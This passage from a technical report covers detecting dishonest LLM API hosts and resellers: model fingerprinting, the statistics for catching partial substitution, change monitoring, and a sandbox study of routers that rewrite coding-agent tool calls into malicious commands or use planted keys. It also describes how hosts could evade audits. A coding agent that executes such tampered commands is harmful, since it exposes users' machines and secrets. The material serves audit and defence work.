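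Asking a model for its name works much less well. In *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer, possibly because their training data included text from better-known models. In *STEMMA* (2026), models that named the wrong developer mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Reasoning models seem to do better. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), four of them gave the right model family in 314 of 320 trials, but none gave its exact name. Knowing only the family wouldn't reveal that a host had swapped a large model for a smaller one from the same family.

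Models can't reliably recognise their own writing. When *Know Thyself?* (2025) asked them which of ten models had written a text, they answered correctly about 10% of the time, no better than guessing. A host can also use hidden instructions to dictate the name a model gives when asked what it is, as Cai and colleagues did.

### Weighing two candidate models

Suppose model A answers 42 with probability 0.6 and model B with probability 0.3. An endpoint answers 42 in 12 of 20 tries. The likelihood ratio compares how probable those answers are under each model:

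$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.3}\right)^{12}\left(\frac{0.4}{0.7}\right)^{8}\approx 47$$

The answers are therefore about 47 times as likely under A as under B. A tester who had thought B four times as likely as A should now think A about 12 times as likely as B. If the endpoint had answered 42 only nine times, the ratio would have been 1.1, which is almost no evidence either way.

Ratios from different questions multiply if the answers are independent, so several weak clues can together provide strong evidence. Researchers usually add the ratios' natural logarithms instead, which are measured in nats. A ratio of 47 to 1 is about 3.8 nats.

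The ratio only compares A with B. A third model that answers 42 with probability 0.6 would fit as well as A, and the tester would need other questions to tell the two apart.

### Checking a claim with a few hundred tokens

Bruckner's method checks one claimed model against a trusted reference:

1. Enrol the reference. The tester asks it for things like numbers, letters, colours, animals and coin flips, in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. There are 40 prompts, usually repeated 30 times each at temperature 1 with reasoning off.
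2. Send a random selection of the prompts to the endpoint, about 15 times each.
3. Calculate the distance between the two sets of answers for each prompt, and average the distances.
4. Accept the claim if the average is below a threshold.

The distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions, $p$ and $q$, with their average, $m$:

$$\text{JSD}(p,q)=\frac12\sum_i p_i\log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i}+\frac12\sum_i q_i\log_2\frac{q_i}{m_i},\qquad m_i=\frac{p_i+q_i}{2}$$

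The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. For models A and B above, it is 0.067. When one model's answers to a prompt were split into two halves, the median distance between the halves was 0.075, so that question alone couldn't reliably separate A from B. The median distance between different models was 0.489.

Bruckner measured the error rate at the threshold where the test rejects the right model as often as it accepts a wrong one. It was 23.3% with one prompt, 10.6% with eight, 9.5% with 16 and 7.3% with all 40. An audit with 16 prompts takes 240 one-token answers and about 16,000 input tokens, which costs well under a cent for most models.

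Even the lowest error rate is too high to support an accusation, since the test would flag about 7 of every 100 honest endpoints.

The test is also less accurate when the reference comes from a different host. Bruckner measured a median distance of 0.227 across 34 pairs of hosts serving the same model, compared with 0.140 within one deployment and 0.463 between different models. Ten pairs were further apart than the closest 5% of different-model pairs. Bruckner overstates this by saying that the ten differ more than two distinct models typically do, since the typical distance is 0.463. Llama 3.2 3B on Cloudflare and Parasail did exceed that, at 0.716, but GPT-4 on Azure and on OpenAI's own service, another pair Bruckner singles out, was at 0.392.

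Bruckner considers three kinds of dishonest provider. One substitutes a model without inspecting the traffic, and the accuracy figures cover this case. Another recognises published test prompts and answers them with the genuine model. To counter this, Bruckner proposes rewording the questions for every audit, but doesn't test whether rewording preserves the fingerprint. The tester would also have to record the reference fingerprint again with the new wording.

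The most capable provider imitates the claimed model's answers to any everyday question. Bruckner argues that this would cost nearly as much as running the real model. That seems too optimistic, because short answers cost little to generate, so a provider could use the real model for them and a substitute for longer work.

### The Forty Questions audit

Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, used the census questions to identify which of 94 models is answering. Each model's profile records how often it gave each answer in about eight tries per question. If a model gave an answer $n$ times in $N$ tries, a new reply with that answer adds the logarithm of

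$$\frac{n+0.1}{N+0.1V}$$

to the model's score, where $V$ is the number of different answers from all the models, plus one. If $N$ is 8 and $V$ is 20, an answer that the model gave six times counts as having a probability of 0.61, and one that it never gave counts as 0.01. The added 0.1 prevents a single unexpected answer from ruling out the right model. The model with the highest total is the best match.

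In tests on answers left out of the profiles, ten questions, each asked once, were enough to identify the exact model 54.5% of the time. Accuracy rose to 92.5% with forty questions and 98.4% with all 96. Guessing would be right 1.1% of the time. In a blind test on DeepInfra, Parikh identified all ten models with nearly the full set of questions, and eight of the ten with the best 20 questions.

In October 2026, Parikh pinned 104 endpoints of 14 open-weight models on OpenRouter and asked each one all 96 questions four times. The 36,918 calls cost $7.20, or about 7 cents per endpoint. Four endpoints returned no data and four served a model without a profile, which left 96 endpoints of 13 models.

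Parikh scored these in two ways. One score is the claimed model's rank among the 94 profiles, which should be first. The other is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the endpoint's answers and the pooled answers of the same model's other hosts, with a p-value from 1,000 random shuffles of the labels. This peer test needs no reference deployment, but it can't detect a fault that all the hosts share.

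### Correcting for many comparisons

If all 96 endpoints were honest, testing each at the 0.05 threshold would still flag about five. The Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of even one false accusation below 5% by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. Here that would lower the threshold to about 0.0005, but 1,000 shuffles can't produce a p-value much below 0.001, so no endpoint could have failed.

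Parikh instead used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false flags among all the flags. The tester sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last position $k$ at which

$$p_{(k)}\le\frac{k}{m}\times0.05$$

The tester then flags every endpoint up to that position. With five hosts and p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.02, 0.3 and 0.6, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the tester flags the first three hosts. Bonferroni would flag only the first. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a screening round with follow-up tests, but Bonferroni is safer before publicly naming a provider.

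After the correction, the tests flagged 22 endpoints, of which about one would be a false alarm on average. That estimate is rough because the tests aren't independent. Hosts of the same model are compared with each other, so one bad host can make the honest ones look unusual.

A tester may also have several p-values for a single endpoint. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask a reseller five multiple-choice questions 50 times each and calculate a p-value for each question. If one p-value is 0.001 and the other four are 0.5, their simple average is 0.4, which hides the strong result. The researchers instead use the Cauchy combination test, which converts each p-value to $\tan[\pi(0.5-p)]$, averages those values and converts the average back to a p-value. Here the result is 0.005. The test can be used even when the results for different questions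 are related.

Miao and colleagues tried all 240 ways of replacing one of 16 models with another. For the four claimed models they studied in detail, more than 99.5% of verdicts were correct. An audit of 250 requests cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents.

### What explained the flagged endpoints

Of the 96 endpoints, 92 matched the model they claimed. The other four were among the 22 that failed the peer test:

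| Claimed model | Best match | Rank of claimed model | Extra input tokens billed | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | Gemma 4 31B | 91 | 3 | Gemma 4 under Llama's name |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | Mistral Small 2603 | 5 | 12 | Unresolved |
| Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2 | 2 | 19 | Probably reasoning turned off |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Qwen 3.8 27B | 4 | 79 | Unresolved |

The extra tokens are those the endpoint billed beyond the number that other hosts of the same model billed for the same message. They can come from hidden text, a different template, or a different tokenizer, the part of a model that splits text into tokens.

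There is strong evidence that the endpoint listed as Maverick was serving Gemma 4. When asked for its name, it returned Gemma 4 in two of three replies, while two other Maverick hosts always returned Llama. It billed 20, 43 and 24 input tokens for three test messages, the same as hosts of Gemma 4, while genuine Maverick hosts billed 15, 40 and 21. The provider told Parikh that it was serving Meta's official 8-bit Llama release, but did not address the token counts. OpenRouter reproduced the counts, and by 20 October it no longer listed the endpoint.

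A buyer could easily have reached this endpoint without choosing it. On the day of the audit, four of ten calls to Maverick through OpenRouter's default routing returned token counts that matched this endpoint's. Buyers also had no reason to suspect it from its price of $0.85 per million output tokens, which fell between the $0.65 and $1.00 charged by the two other hosts.

The Kimi K2.5 endpoint's extra tokens almost disappeared when Parikh supplied a system prompt, so the host had probably been adding a default one. The answers still looked like those of Kimi K2, an older model that doesn't reason before answering. However, the answers of three other K2.5 hosts also looked like K2's when Parikh turned their reasoning off, so the fingerprint can't distinguish K2.5 without reasoning from K2.

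The Mistral endpoint belongs to the model's developer, but it may be a poor reference. It could be serving a newer release under the old name, or the right weights with a fixed hidden prompt.

The DeepSeek endpoint was a near miss, and its best match changed to Grok 4.5 in follow-up runs. It produced 2,100 to 3,800 reasoning tokens on simple questions, while another host with the same 79 extra tokens produced 42 to 485. Parikh thinks the evidence suggests the endpoint wasn't running the claimed weights, but can't say what it was running.

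The other 18 flagged endpoints still matched their claimed models. Parikh doesn't trace the cause for each one, but reasoning settings probably explain some of the flags. Of the 15 hosts of DeepSeek V4 Flash, 11 reasoned on nearly every call, three never did and one did on 38% of calls. The two genuine Maverick hosts probably failed because the Gemma endpoint was in their comparison group.

Parikh built the audit's profiles through default routing, so they could contain answers from the bad endpoints. When Parikh rescored the endpoints against profiles from pinned hosts, all four mismatches and 90 of 91 matches stayed the same. Like the benchmark scores, the rate of four mismatches in 96 doesn't apply to anonymous providers.

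### Resellers that mostly claimed closed models

For anonymous sellers, the main source is again the audit by Zhang and colleagues at CISPA, a German security research centre, first published in March 2026. They chose three popular services from the 17 they had found in 187 papers and tested eight models on each in late 2025. Individuals ran two services and a registered company ran the third. Six of the models were closed GPT and Gemini versions, and two were DeepSeek models with public weights.

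They identified models with LLMmap, which sends specially written questions and matches the replies to the nearest of 60 models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints matched a model other than the one they claimed:

- Three claimed a closed model but matched a small open-weight one. GPT-4o mini matched Qwen2.5 7B at one reseller, and GPT-5 matched GLM-4 9B at two.
- Four claimed a DeepSeek model. Two offered the reasoning version but matched the non-reasoning one, while the others matched an older DeepSeek release and Gemma 2 9B.
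- Four matched a newer or larger closed model from the same developer, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash instead of 2.0 Flash. Cost-cutting is an unlikely explanation for these.

Chance errors probably explain few of the failures. In a controlled test with known models, LLMmap wrongly failed 3% of honest endpoints and missed 5% of substitutions. At that 3% rate, it would wrongly fail fewer than one in 24 honest endpoints on average.

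The largest fall in quality was at three resellers' endpoints that matched Gemini 2.5 Flash in the fingerprint test. On MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions from US medical licensing exams, Google's own Gemini 2.5 Flash service scored 83.82%. The resellers all scored about 37%, and the largest gap was 47.21 percentage points. On a legal test, they scored 40 to 43 points below Google's service.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers turned off or reduced the model's reasoning to save money. That alone seems too small a change to explain the results, because DeepSeek's official non-reasoning model got 73% of the same medical questions right. A length limit that cut off answers could lower accuracy more. The three resellers agreed with Google's answers on almost the same share of questions, 49.57% to 49.65%, so they may have used the same upstream supplier. A fault in how the test handled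 unofficial endpoints could also explain the similarity. The published results don't settle the cause, but they show that buyers need to test quality even after confirming the model's identity.

### Hidden prompts and changed settings

Hidden prompts make identification less accurate, but still possible. When Parikh tested 14 models with the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant", accuracy fell by 6 to 9 points. It fell by 9 to 16 points when the prompt told the models to be "Ava, a friendly assistant". By asking 31 questions four times each, Parikh still identified the models 91% to 94% of the time.

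Tests that require a host's answers to match the reference exactly are more fragile. Miao and colleagues kept the claimed model but changed its settings. Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69% of the time after minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt. DeepSeek's model passed at most 1% of the time after somewhat larger ones, such as an instruction to answer in lower case.

A model's choice of tools seems more stable than its wording. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) offers a model several tools that do the same job, such as three calendars, and counts which one the model picks. It uses 20 such situations and repeats each 50 times. When system prompts were added to honest models, Model Equality Testing wrongly rejected 67%, the rank-based test 53% and the tool-choice test 7%. The tool-choice test also distinguished all 630 pairs of different open-weight models, although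 none had more than 14 billion parameters.

In Parikh's audit, 19 of 95 endpoints billed more input tokens than their peers, a possible sign of hidden prompts, and 15 of those still matched the claimed model. But a normal bill doesn't rule out hidden prompts. Five closed models gave the current date even though their bills showed no extra tokens, and a dishonest provider could change the count.

Token counts are also poor evidence of a model's family. Chen (2026), in *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage*, found a rule that correctly classified all 12 pairs of models used to develop it. Of 12 new pairs, only six returned enough data to score, and the rule missed two of the four whose models shared a family.

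### Close relatives, updates and missing models

A fingerprint may not distinguish a model from one derived from it. Bruckner measured a distance of 0.141 between the answers of Qwen3 235B and those of Palmyra X5, which the company Writer sells as its own model. That is about the same as the distance between two halves of one model's answers. Writer has not named a base model for Palmyra X5, and similar answers don't prove that one model came from the other. A derived model can also answer differently from its base. Nvidia built one of its Nemotron models from Llama 3.3, but that model's answers are closer to those of Qwen models, presumably because of heavy further training.

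*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test for whether one model was derived from another. It compares the similarity of the two models' outputs with the similarity between unrelated models. On more than 600 models, 90% to 95% of the pairs the test flagged were related, and it found 80% to 90% of the related pairs. But the largest model had 4 billion parameters, far fewer than most models that people buy access to.

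Profiles also go out of date when a developer updates a model without changing its name. In Parikh's follow-up, the favourite answers matched the original ones on 89% of questions after intervals of weeks to three months. Bruckner did not measure changes over several months. Auditors therefore need to refresh profiles before each audit, as they do references.

The hardest case is a model that isn't in the panel, because the method still returns the nearest match. In the reseller audit, two GPT-5 endpoints matched GLM-4 9B but scored only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5 on competition maths, which is implausibly good for a 9-billion-parameter model. They may have been running a stronger model that the panel lacked, or GPT-5 with added instructions.

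A tester can measure how closely such false matches fit by removing one model's profile at a time and scoring that model's answers against the remaining profiles. If an endpoint fits its best match no better than the removed models fit theirs, the tester should record it as unidentified.

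## Sample sizes when a provider cheats only some of the time

A host can answer some requests with the claimed model and others with a substitute. This mixed serving saves less money than full substitution, but it is much harder to detect. It can also happen by accident. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites the infrastructure bugs that degraded Claude's answers in 2025. The bugs went undetected for weeks, even though at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

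The detection rates below for mixed serving come from mixtures that researchers made themselves, so they measure how well the tests work but not how many providers mix models this way.

### Why small shares need large samples

Suppose a share $q$ of requests goes to the substitute. If the claimed model averages $\mu_P$ on some score and the substitute averages $\mu_R$, the host averages

$$(1-q)\mu_P+q\mu_R=\mu_P+q(\mu_R-\mu_P)$$

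If a provider substitutes another model on a share $q$ of requests, the gap between the provider and the reference is $q$ times as large as under full substitution. The number of requests needed to detect a gap scales with the inverse square of the gap, so detecting substitution on 10% of requests takes about 100 times as many requests as detecting full substitution.

For example, suppose the claimed model gets 90% of benchmark questions right and the substitute 75%. With 80% power at the 0.05 threshold, the numbers are:

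| Share from the substitute | Host's score | Questions per side |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75% | 97 |
| 50% | 82.5% | 330 |
| 10% | 88.5% | 6,700 |
| 1% | 89.85% | 630,000 |

The increase is a little smaller than $1/q^2$ because scores near 90% vary less than scores near 75%. At 1.1 cents per question, testing for a 10% share would cost about $74 per side, and testing for a 1% share about $6,900.

Comparing whole distributions of answers doesn't avoid the problem. In the earlier example with two possible answers, the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) was 0.18. If only 10% of answers came from the substitute, the squared MMD would be 0.0018.

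### Checks that can judge a single answer

Some checks can show that one particular answer came from the wrong model, as recomputing the answer on a trusted copy sometimes can. If such a check never makes a mistake, the chance of catching at least one substituted answer in $n$ random requests is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

At $q=1\%$, 300 checks give a 95% chance, compared with the 630,000 benchmark questions needed for 80% power.

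The same formula gives an upper limit on cheating when all the checks come back clean. The limit is the share that would produce a clean run only 5% of the time, so $(1-q)^n=0.05$. Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-q)=\ln0.05\approx-3$. For small $q$, $\ln(1-q)$ is close to $-q$, so

$$q\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If n checks all come back clean, the share of requests on which the provider cheats is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. That limit is about 1% for 300 checks and about 6% for 50. For 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n.

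If the check catches only a fraction $s$ of substituted answers, the limit rises to $3/(ns)$. A check that catches half of them therefore needs 600 clean results to support the 1% limit.

False alarms are harder to deal with. A check that wrongly flags one genuine answer in 100 will raise about three alarms in 300 checks of an honest host. To keep the chance of any false alarm in $n$ checks below 5%, the rate per check has to be below $0.05/n$. A tester can try to establish this by running the check on $N$ genuine answers. If none is flagged, the false-alarm rate is at most about $3/N$, which is low enough for only $N/60$ checks. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* reports the same limits of 16 checks with 1,000 reference answers, 50 with 3,000 and 166 with 10,000. Running 300 checks would require 18,000 reference answers.

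### The experiments of Cai and colleagues

Cai and colleagues tried several tests on models that had been swapped for lower-precision versions:

| Test | What they tried it on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers trained on each version's writing | Four models and their 8-bit versions | 49% to 52% correct, where guessing gets 50% |
| Asking for the model's size or precision | The same four models | Under 5% correct |
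| MMD | Llama 70B models with 20% of answers from an 8-bit version | Power of about 5%, the same as the false-positive rate |
| MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark | Five models and their 8-bit versions | Scores within half a point |
| Exact match at temperature 0 | 100 prompts sent to hosted and local copies | No matches, so the test would flag every honest host |

On the smaller models, MMD had power below 20% even when every answer came from the 8-bit version. These experiments mostly cover a subtle change that often does little harm, so they don't show that the tests would miss a host that sent 20% of requests to a much smaller model. In earlier research, the same type of classifier distinguished larger from smaller models in one family about 80% of the time.

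Cai and colleagues also argue that a host could recognise known benchmark questions and use the genuine model only for those. They did not test this, so they give no detection rate. If a host recognised every question, a larger sample wouldn't help detect the substitution.

In a later version of the paper, Cai and colleagues call software-only methods "fundamentally unreliable". That seems fair when a host recognises the test, but too strong when it substitutes at random. Two methods from 2026 can often catch random substitution with a few hundred requests or fewer.

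### IRIS and the share of unusual answers

IRIS, the method in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, prompts an endpoint for random strings, such as 16 coin flips written as 0s and 1s. A classifier trained on answers from known models then estimates the probability that each string was produced by the model the provider claims to serve. An answer counts as a "tell" if it looks less typical of the claimed model than nearly all of that model's own answers.

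The tester sets the budget before contacting the suspect host. Using the reference and a set of possible substitutes, they measure how often each one produces tells. IRIS then picks the prompt that needs the fewest requests to detect a chosen share and fixes that number. If the claimed model produces tells at rate $a$, the substitute at rate $s$ and the host at rate $f$, the estimated share is

$$\hat q=\frac{f-a}{s-a}$$

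For example, if $a$ is 5%, $s$ is 85% and 20 of 80 answers are tells, the estimate is 25%.

The researchers mixed real answers from 17 models on OpenRouter and tested samples of 80. In some runs, they left the substitute out of the training data:

| Share from the substitute | Detected, known substitute | Detected, unknown substitute |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11% | 14% |
| 10% | 30% | 32% |
| 20% | 67% | 61% |
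| 30% | 85% | 78% |
| 50% | 96% | 91% |

The figures for known substitutes cover only the 218 of 272 model pairs that were distinct enough in a preliminary check. Many of the excluded pairs were closely related models, such as different sizes of Qwen3, which are natural choices for a host that wants to save money. The false-positive rate averaged 1.7% but was 56% for the worst pair.

The planned budgets were also often too small. To reach 90% power against a provider that cheats on 30% of requests, IRIS set a budget of 112 requests on average. Actual power averaged 73%, and only 18% of the usable pairs reached the target. Each plan relied on only about 33 calibration answers, so a tester should collect far more calibration answers than that.

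Differences between honest hosts are a bigger problem, because a tester who takes the reference from one host and tests another could easily get a false alarm. IRIS distinguished 14 of 15 pairs of OpenRouter hosts serving the same open-weight model, including hosts that declared the same precision. The 1.7% figure applies only when the honest answers come from the same endpoint as the reference.

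IRIS detected 4-bit versions of Qwen3 more easily as the model got larger. Tells made up 35% of answers from the version with 0.6 billion parameters and 100% from the one with 4 billion. If a host used the 4-bit version for 10% of requests, by the $3/(qs)$ formula it would take 86 requests to catch at least one tell from the smaller model and 30 from the larger. But one tell isn't enough to accuse a host, because up to 3% of answers were tells when the researchers compared two genuine 16-bit runs of the smallest model. At a 3% rate, 30 genuine answers would include at least one tell 60% of the time.

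The paper also reports near-perfect detection of quantized Llama 3 70B with an ordinary text classifier instead of IRIS. On answers that Gao and colleagues had collected, the classifier scored 1.00 for the 4-bit version and 0.99 for the 8-bit version, where 0.5 is chance. For Llama 3 8B, the scores were 0.53 and 0.45. Cai and colleagues could not detect an 8-bit Llama 70B with their classifiers, so the high 70B scores may depend on the prompts or on the particular quantized copy.

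*API-TAIL* can detect smaller shares of substituted requests, but it needs a self-hosted copy of the claimed model. With 200 ordinary prompts, it detected a 10% share at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and answer length. Substitutes from another model family were the easiest to detect, at 54% to 96% of the time even with a 5% share. The previous Qwen release was harder to detect. In one deployment with short answers, a 10% share was detected 33% of the time with 200 requests and 62% with 400. Each 200-request audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges and used two to eight minutes of GPU time.

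*API-TAIL* flags a host only when more than five to eight of the 200 answers look very unlikely, depending on the model and answer length. A host that substitutes 1% of its answers would replace about two of the 200, so an audit of this size would almost certainly miss it.

### Spreading the requests

All these calculations assume that the test requests are a random sample of the traffic the buyer cares about. To get close to that, a tester can do the following:

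- **Use ordinary-looking prompts.** Requests for random strings stand out. In the IRIS study, a simple filter recognised three of four reworded versions. The researchers suggest asking for a few random characters at the start of a real task, but they did not test this. Prompts from the buyer's own work, with private details removed, are a good alternative.
- **Write fresh questions.** Each question should be new, private and used only once per host, so that the host can't match it to a published benchmark or an earlier audit.
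- **Use several accounts and regions, where the provider's terms allow it.** A host could treat some customers differently, for example by sending malicious code only to certain users. If 300 clean checks are split evenly between six accounts, the limit is 1% for the whole sample but 6% for each account.
- **Send requests at random times.** A host may use the substitute only when it is busy, and requests sent close together are likely to go to the same model.

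IRIS simulated a host that served a substitute model for 30% of the time, tested with 80 requests. Power fell from 100% to 77% when the host switched models in runs of about 16 requests. The sample then covered only about five runs, and the chance that the genuine model served all five is $0.7^5$, or 17%. In such cases, the $n$ in the $3/n$ rule should be the number of runs, not the number of requests.

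If a buyer's check catches half of substituted answers, the formula gives $3/(0.05\times0.5)=120$ requests to rule out a 5% substitution rate. Spreading them randomly over two weeks would be much better than sending them in one afternoon.

### Repeating the audit after a clean result

A host that passes an audit can change its model the next day. Full audits are too expensive to run every hour, but researchers have developed much cheaper tests that check an endpoint for any change.

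In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. They requested one token back, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. Log probabilities vary slightly from request to request, so the researchers compared averages over adjacent 24-hour windows. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on open-weight models. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly monitoring would cost about 14 cents a year.

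Only 23% of reachable OpenRouter endpoints returned log probabilities, so Chauvin and colleagues developed a text-only test in 2026. It uses prompts for which two tokens are almost tied at temperature 0. Even a small change to the model can break the tie and make one token the dominant answer. To find such prompts, the tester sends random one-token inputs three times each and keeps those that get different answers. This worked on 78% of 131 endpoints.

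In an earlier run, the researchers picked 53 endpoints from a separate list of 93 and checked them daily for 23 days, sending up to five prompts three times each. They found lasting changes on eight. One occurred because Together AI had redirected Mistral 7B to a different model with 14 billion parameters, according to the company's public changelog. Checking every hour would cost an average of 52 cents per endpoint per year.

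The log-probability study found 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, and the text-only study's results imply about 2.4. If changes happened at random at those rates, the chance of at least one change in the three months after an audit would be between 19% and 45%. These figures come mostly from named companies, and anonymous providers may change their models more often.

Both tests compare an endpoint with its own past, so they can't detect a substitute that was there from the start. They would probably also miss a provider that started using a substitute for 10% of its answers, since this would affect only one or two of the 15 daily answers. A sensible schedule is a small check every day, a full audit after every alert, and additional full audits at random intervals of about a month.

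Repeated audits also produce more false positives. Twelve monthly audits at the 0.05 threshold would have a 46% chance of flagging an honest host at least once. The tester can divide the threshold by 12, or use a sequential test that keeps a running score of the evidence. The score starts at 1 and changes with each answer, and the tester flags the host if it reaches 20. An honest host has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the tester checks. When the host substituted another model on 30% of requests, the IRIS version of this test took an average of 28 requests to catch a different size of the same model and 68 to catch a less closely related one.

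### Confirming and reporting a finding

The first step after a positive result is to repeat the test with new prompts and a threshold chosen in advance. In the earlier example of 100 endpoints with 10 cheats, the first test flagged an average of 8 cheats and 4.5 honest hosts. An independent second test with 80% power and a threshold of 0.01 would leave an average of 6.4 cheats and 0.045 honest hosts.

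A host that cheats on only some requests can pass a second test by chance. With 80 requests, IRIS detected cheating 67% of the time when it affected 20% of responses, so a host cheating at that rate would pass a repeat test of the same size about one time in three. The second sample should therefore be larger than the first.

Repeating the same test also can't rule out an innocent cause that affects every run. *API-TAIL* flagged one endpoint in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones, but the host stated in its documentation that it added its own system prompt. The tester should rerun the reference with likely settings and system prompts, then use a different kind of test, such as token counts or a fingerprint.

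Next, the tester should send the provider the prompts, raw replies, times, settings and request identifiers, and give it a reasonable deadline. Specific questions help, such as which weights and template the endpoint used and whether anything changed on a given date. When Chauvin and colleagues asked providers about suspected changes in 2025, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, while Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly, so a refusal to explain is weak evidence of cheating.

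If an anonymous provider can't be reached, the aggregator is the best place to report the problem, because it can try to reproduce the result and remove the endpoint. A buyer needs much less evidence to stop using an endpoint than to accuse its operator in public. A public report should give the exact endpoint and dates, the numbers of requests and hosts tested, the estimated share with its margin of error, and any reply from the provider. Without other evidence of intent, it should say that the answers were inconsistent with the claimed model, not that the provider committed fraud.

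## Detecting injected code and stolen secrets with planted traps

Benchmarks, equality tests and fingerprints all detect answers that differ from the claimed model's. They would almost never catch a provider that runs the right model but changes one command in a thousand, and they can't catch one that copies passwords out of prompts, because copying leaves the answers unchanged. To detect both, researchers have set traps. They let a coding agent on an isolated test machine run whatever commands the provider returns, and they plant fake secrets in prompts and wait for someone to use them.

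### Why encryption doesn't protect an agent's commands

A coding agent carries out the tool calls in a model's reply, such as commands to run, so whoever handles the reply last can choose what runs on the user's computer. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the user has set the agent to connect to the reseller's forwarding software, called a router, and the encrypted connection ends there. Stricter certificate checks don't help either, because they only confirm that the agent has reached the router the user chose.

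A digital signature from the company running the model would reveal any change made along the way. Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, found no major provider that signs its tool calls, according to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a detailed commentary on their study. They also sent altered tool calls to four coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex. At least 99.6% of the altered calls arrived in a valid format, and none of the agents checked whether they were genuine. Some might still not have run, since an agent can ask the user for permission first.

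A provider that hosts an open-weight model produces the replies itself, so it doesn't need to alter anyone else's. A signature wouldn't protect users from a dishonest provider, because the provider would be signing its own replies.

### How the router study worked

Liu and colleagues bought access to 28 paid routers on the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and on storefronts hosted by Shopify. They collected another 400 free routers from public online communities. Each router went through four stages:

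1. The researchers opened an account and obtained an access key.
2. They connected a coding agent to the router and gave it a random selection of tasks, some of their own and some from Terminal-Bench 2.0. The tasks required the agent to run commands, install packages and edit files.
3. They executed every command that came back in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it could do no damage. The sandbox recorded network connections, changes to files and unusual processes.
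4. Another AI agent reviewed the suspicious runs and classified each as harmless rewriting, potentially malicious or confirmed malicious.

A router counted as injecting code only if it rewrote a tool call into a command or package that an attacker controlled. This rule is sensible because models also produce odd commands and make up package names when no one has tampered with their output. A command that fails, or that no competent programmer would write, isn't enough to show that a router injected code.

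The researchers also gave the routers access to login keys for Amazon Web Services (AWS) and the private key to an Ethereum wallet. They counted an AWS key as used only if they could trace later AWS activity to it.

| Behaviour | 28 paid routers | 400 free routers |
|---|---|---|
| Injected malicious code | 1 | 8 |
| Injected it only under certain conditions | 0 | 2 |
| Used a planted AWS key | 0 | 17 |
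| Emptied the planted wallet | 0 | 1 |

The loss from the wallet was under $50. The two routers that injected code only under certain conditions are more worrying for anyone who relies on testing, because a short test on a Python project would have missed both. One started injecting code only after 50 requests. The other did so only when the agent was running commands without asking permission and the project was written in Rust or Go.

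The groups in the table may overlap. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) reports that 18 routers abused credentials, which matches the 17 AWS cases plus the wallet case. All 18 were free, so they don't include the paid router that injected code, but they could include the eight free routers that did. Between 19 and 27 of the 428 routers (4.4% to 6.3%) therefore injected code, abused credentials or did both.

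Even clear evidence that a planted key was stolen may not identify the thief, because a router can forward requests to another router, and every router in the chain can see the key. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* repeats the study's example, in which the user chooses only a Taobao reseller, but the request also passes through a second reseller and OpenRouter before it reaches the model's host.

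### What a rate of 2.1% does and doesn't cover

Nine of 428 routers injected code, or 2.1%. A common formula for the 95% confidence interval of a small proportion, the Wilson interval, is

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $\hat p=9/428$, $n=428$ and $z=1.96$, it runs from 1.1% to just under 4%.

That interval accounts only for chance variation in a random sample, but Liu and colleagues used a convenience sample of the routers they could find. Most came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, two open-source templates dominate the free ones, and the study left out enterprise and invite-only services. Testing more routers from the same places would narrow the interval, but the result still wouldn't be a rate for the whole market. One person can also run several routers under different names, so the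 nine bad routers could belong to far fewer than nine operators.

The rate is also a share of routers, not requests, so a user's risk is higher than 2.1% if one of the nine is very popular and lower if all nine are obscure. The 2.1% figure is best read as a minimum for the routers in the sample, since the researchers acknowledge that some may have had triggers that the tests never set off.

The study included too few paid routers to show whether paying for access helps. One of the 28 paid routers was bad (3.6%), compared with 2.0% of the free ones, but the confidence interval for the paid group runs from 0.6% to 18%. No paid router used a planted key, but by the 3/n rule the true share that would use one could still be as high as 11%.

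The result carries over even less well to hosts of open-weight models. Someone can set up a free router with a copied template and a cheap server, while a host needs GPUs and so has more to lose. But a host also has more ways to tamper, because it controls the model and its prompt as well as the reply. No published study seems to have run the same sandbox test on these hosts, so their rate could be lower or higher than the routers'.

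### Honest routers on a dishonest path

Liu and colleagues ran two further experiments to find out how traffic ends up with strangers. They deliberately leaked an OpenAI key in Chinese forums and chat groups that router operators use. Other people used the key to generate 100 million tokens, and the researchers could see more than seven sessions of the coding agent Codex. They couldn't always tell from the logs whether a router operator or someone else had picked up the key.

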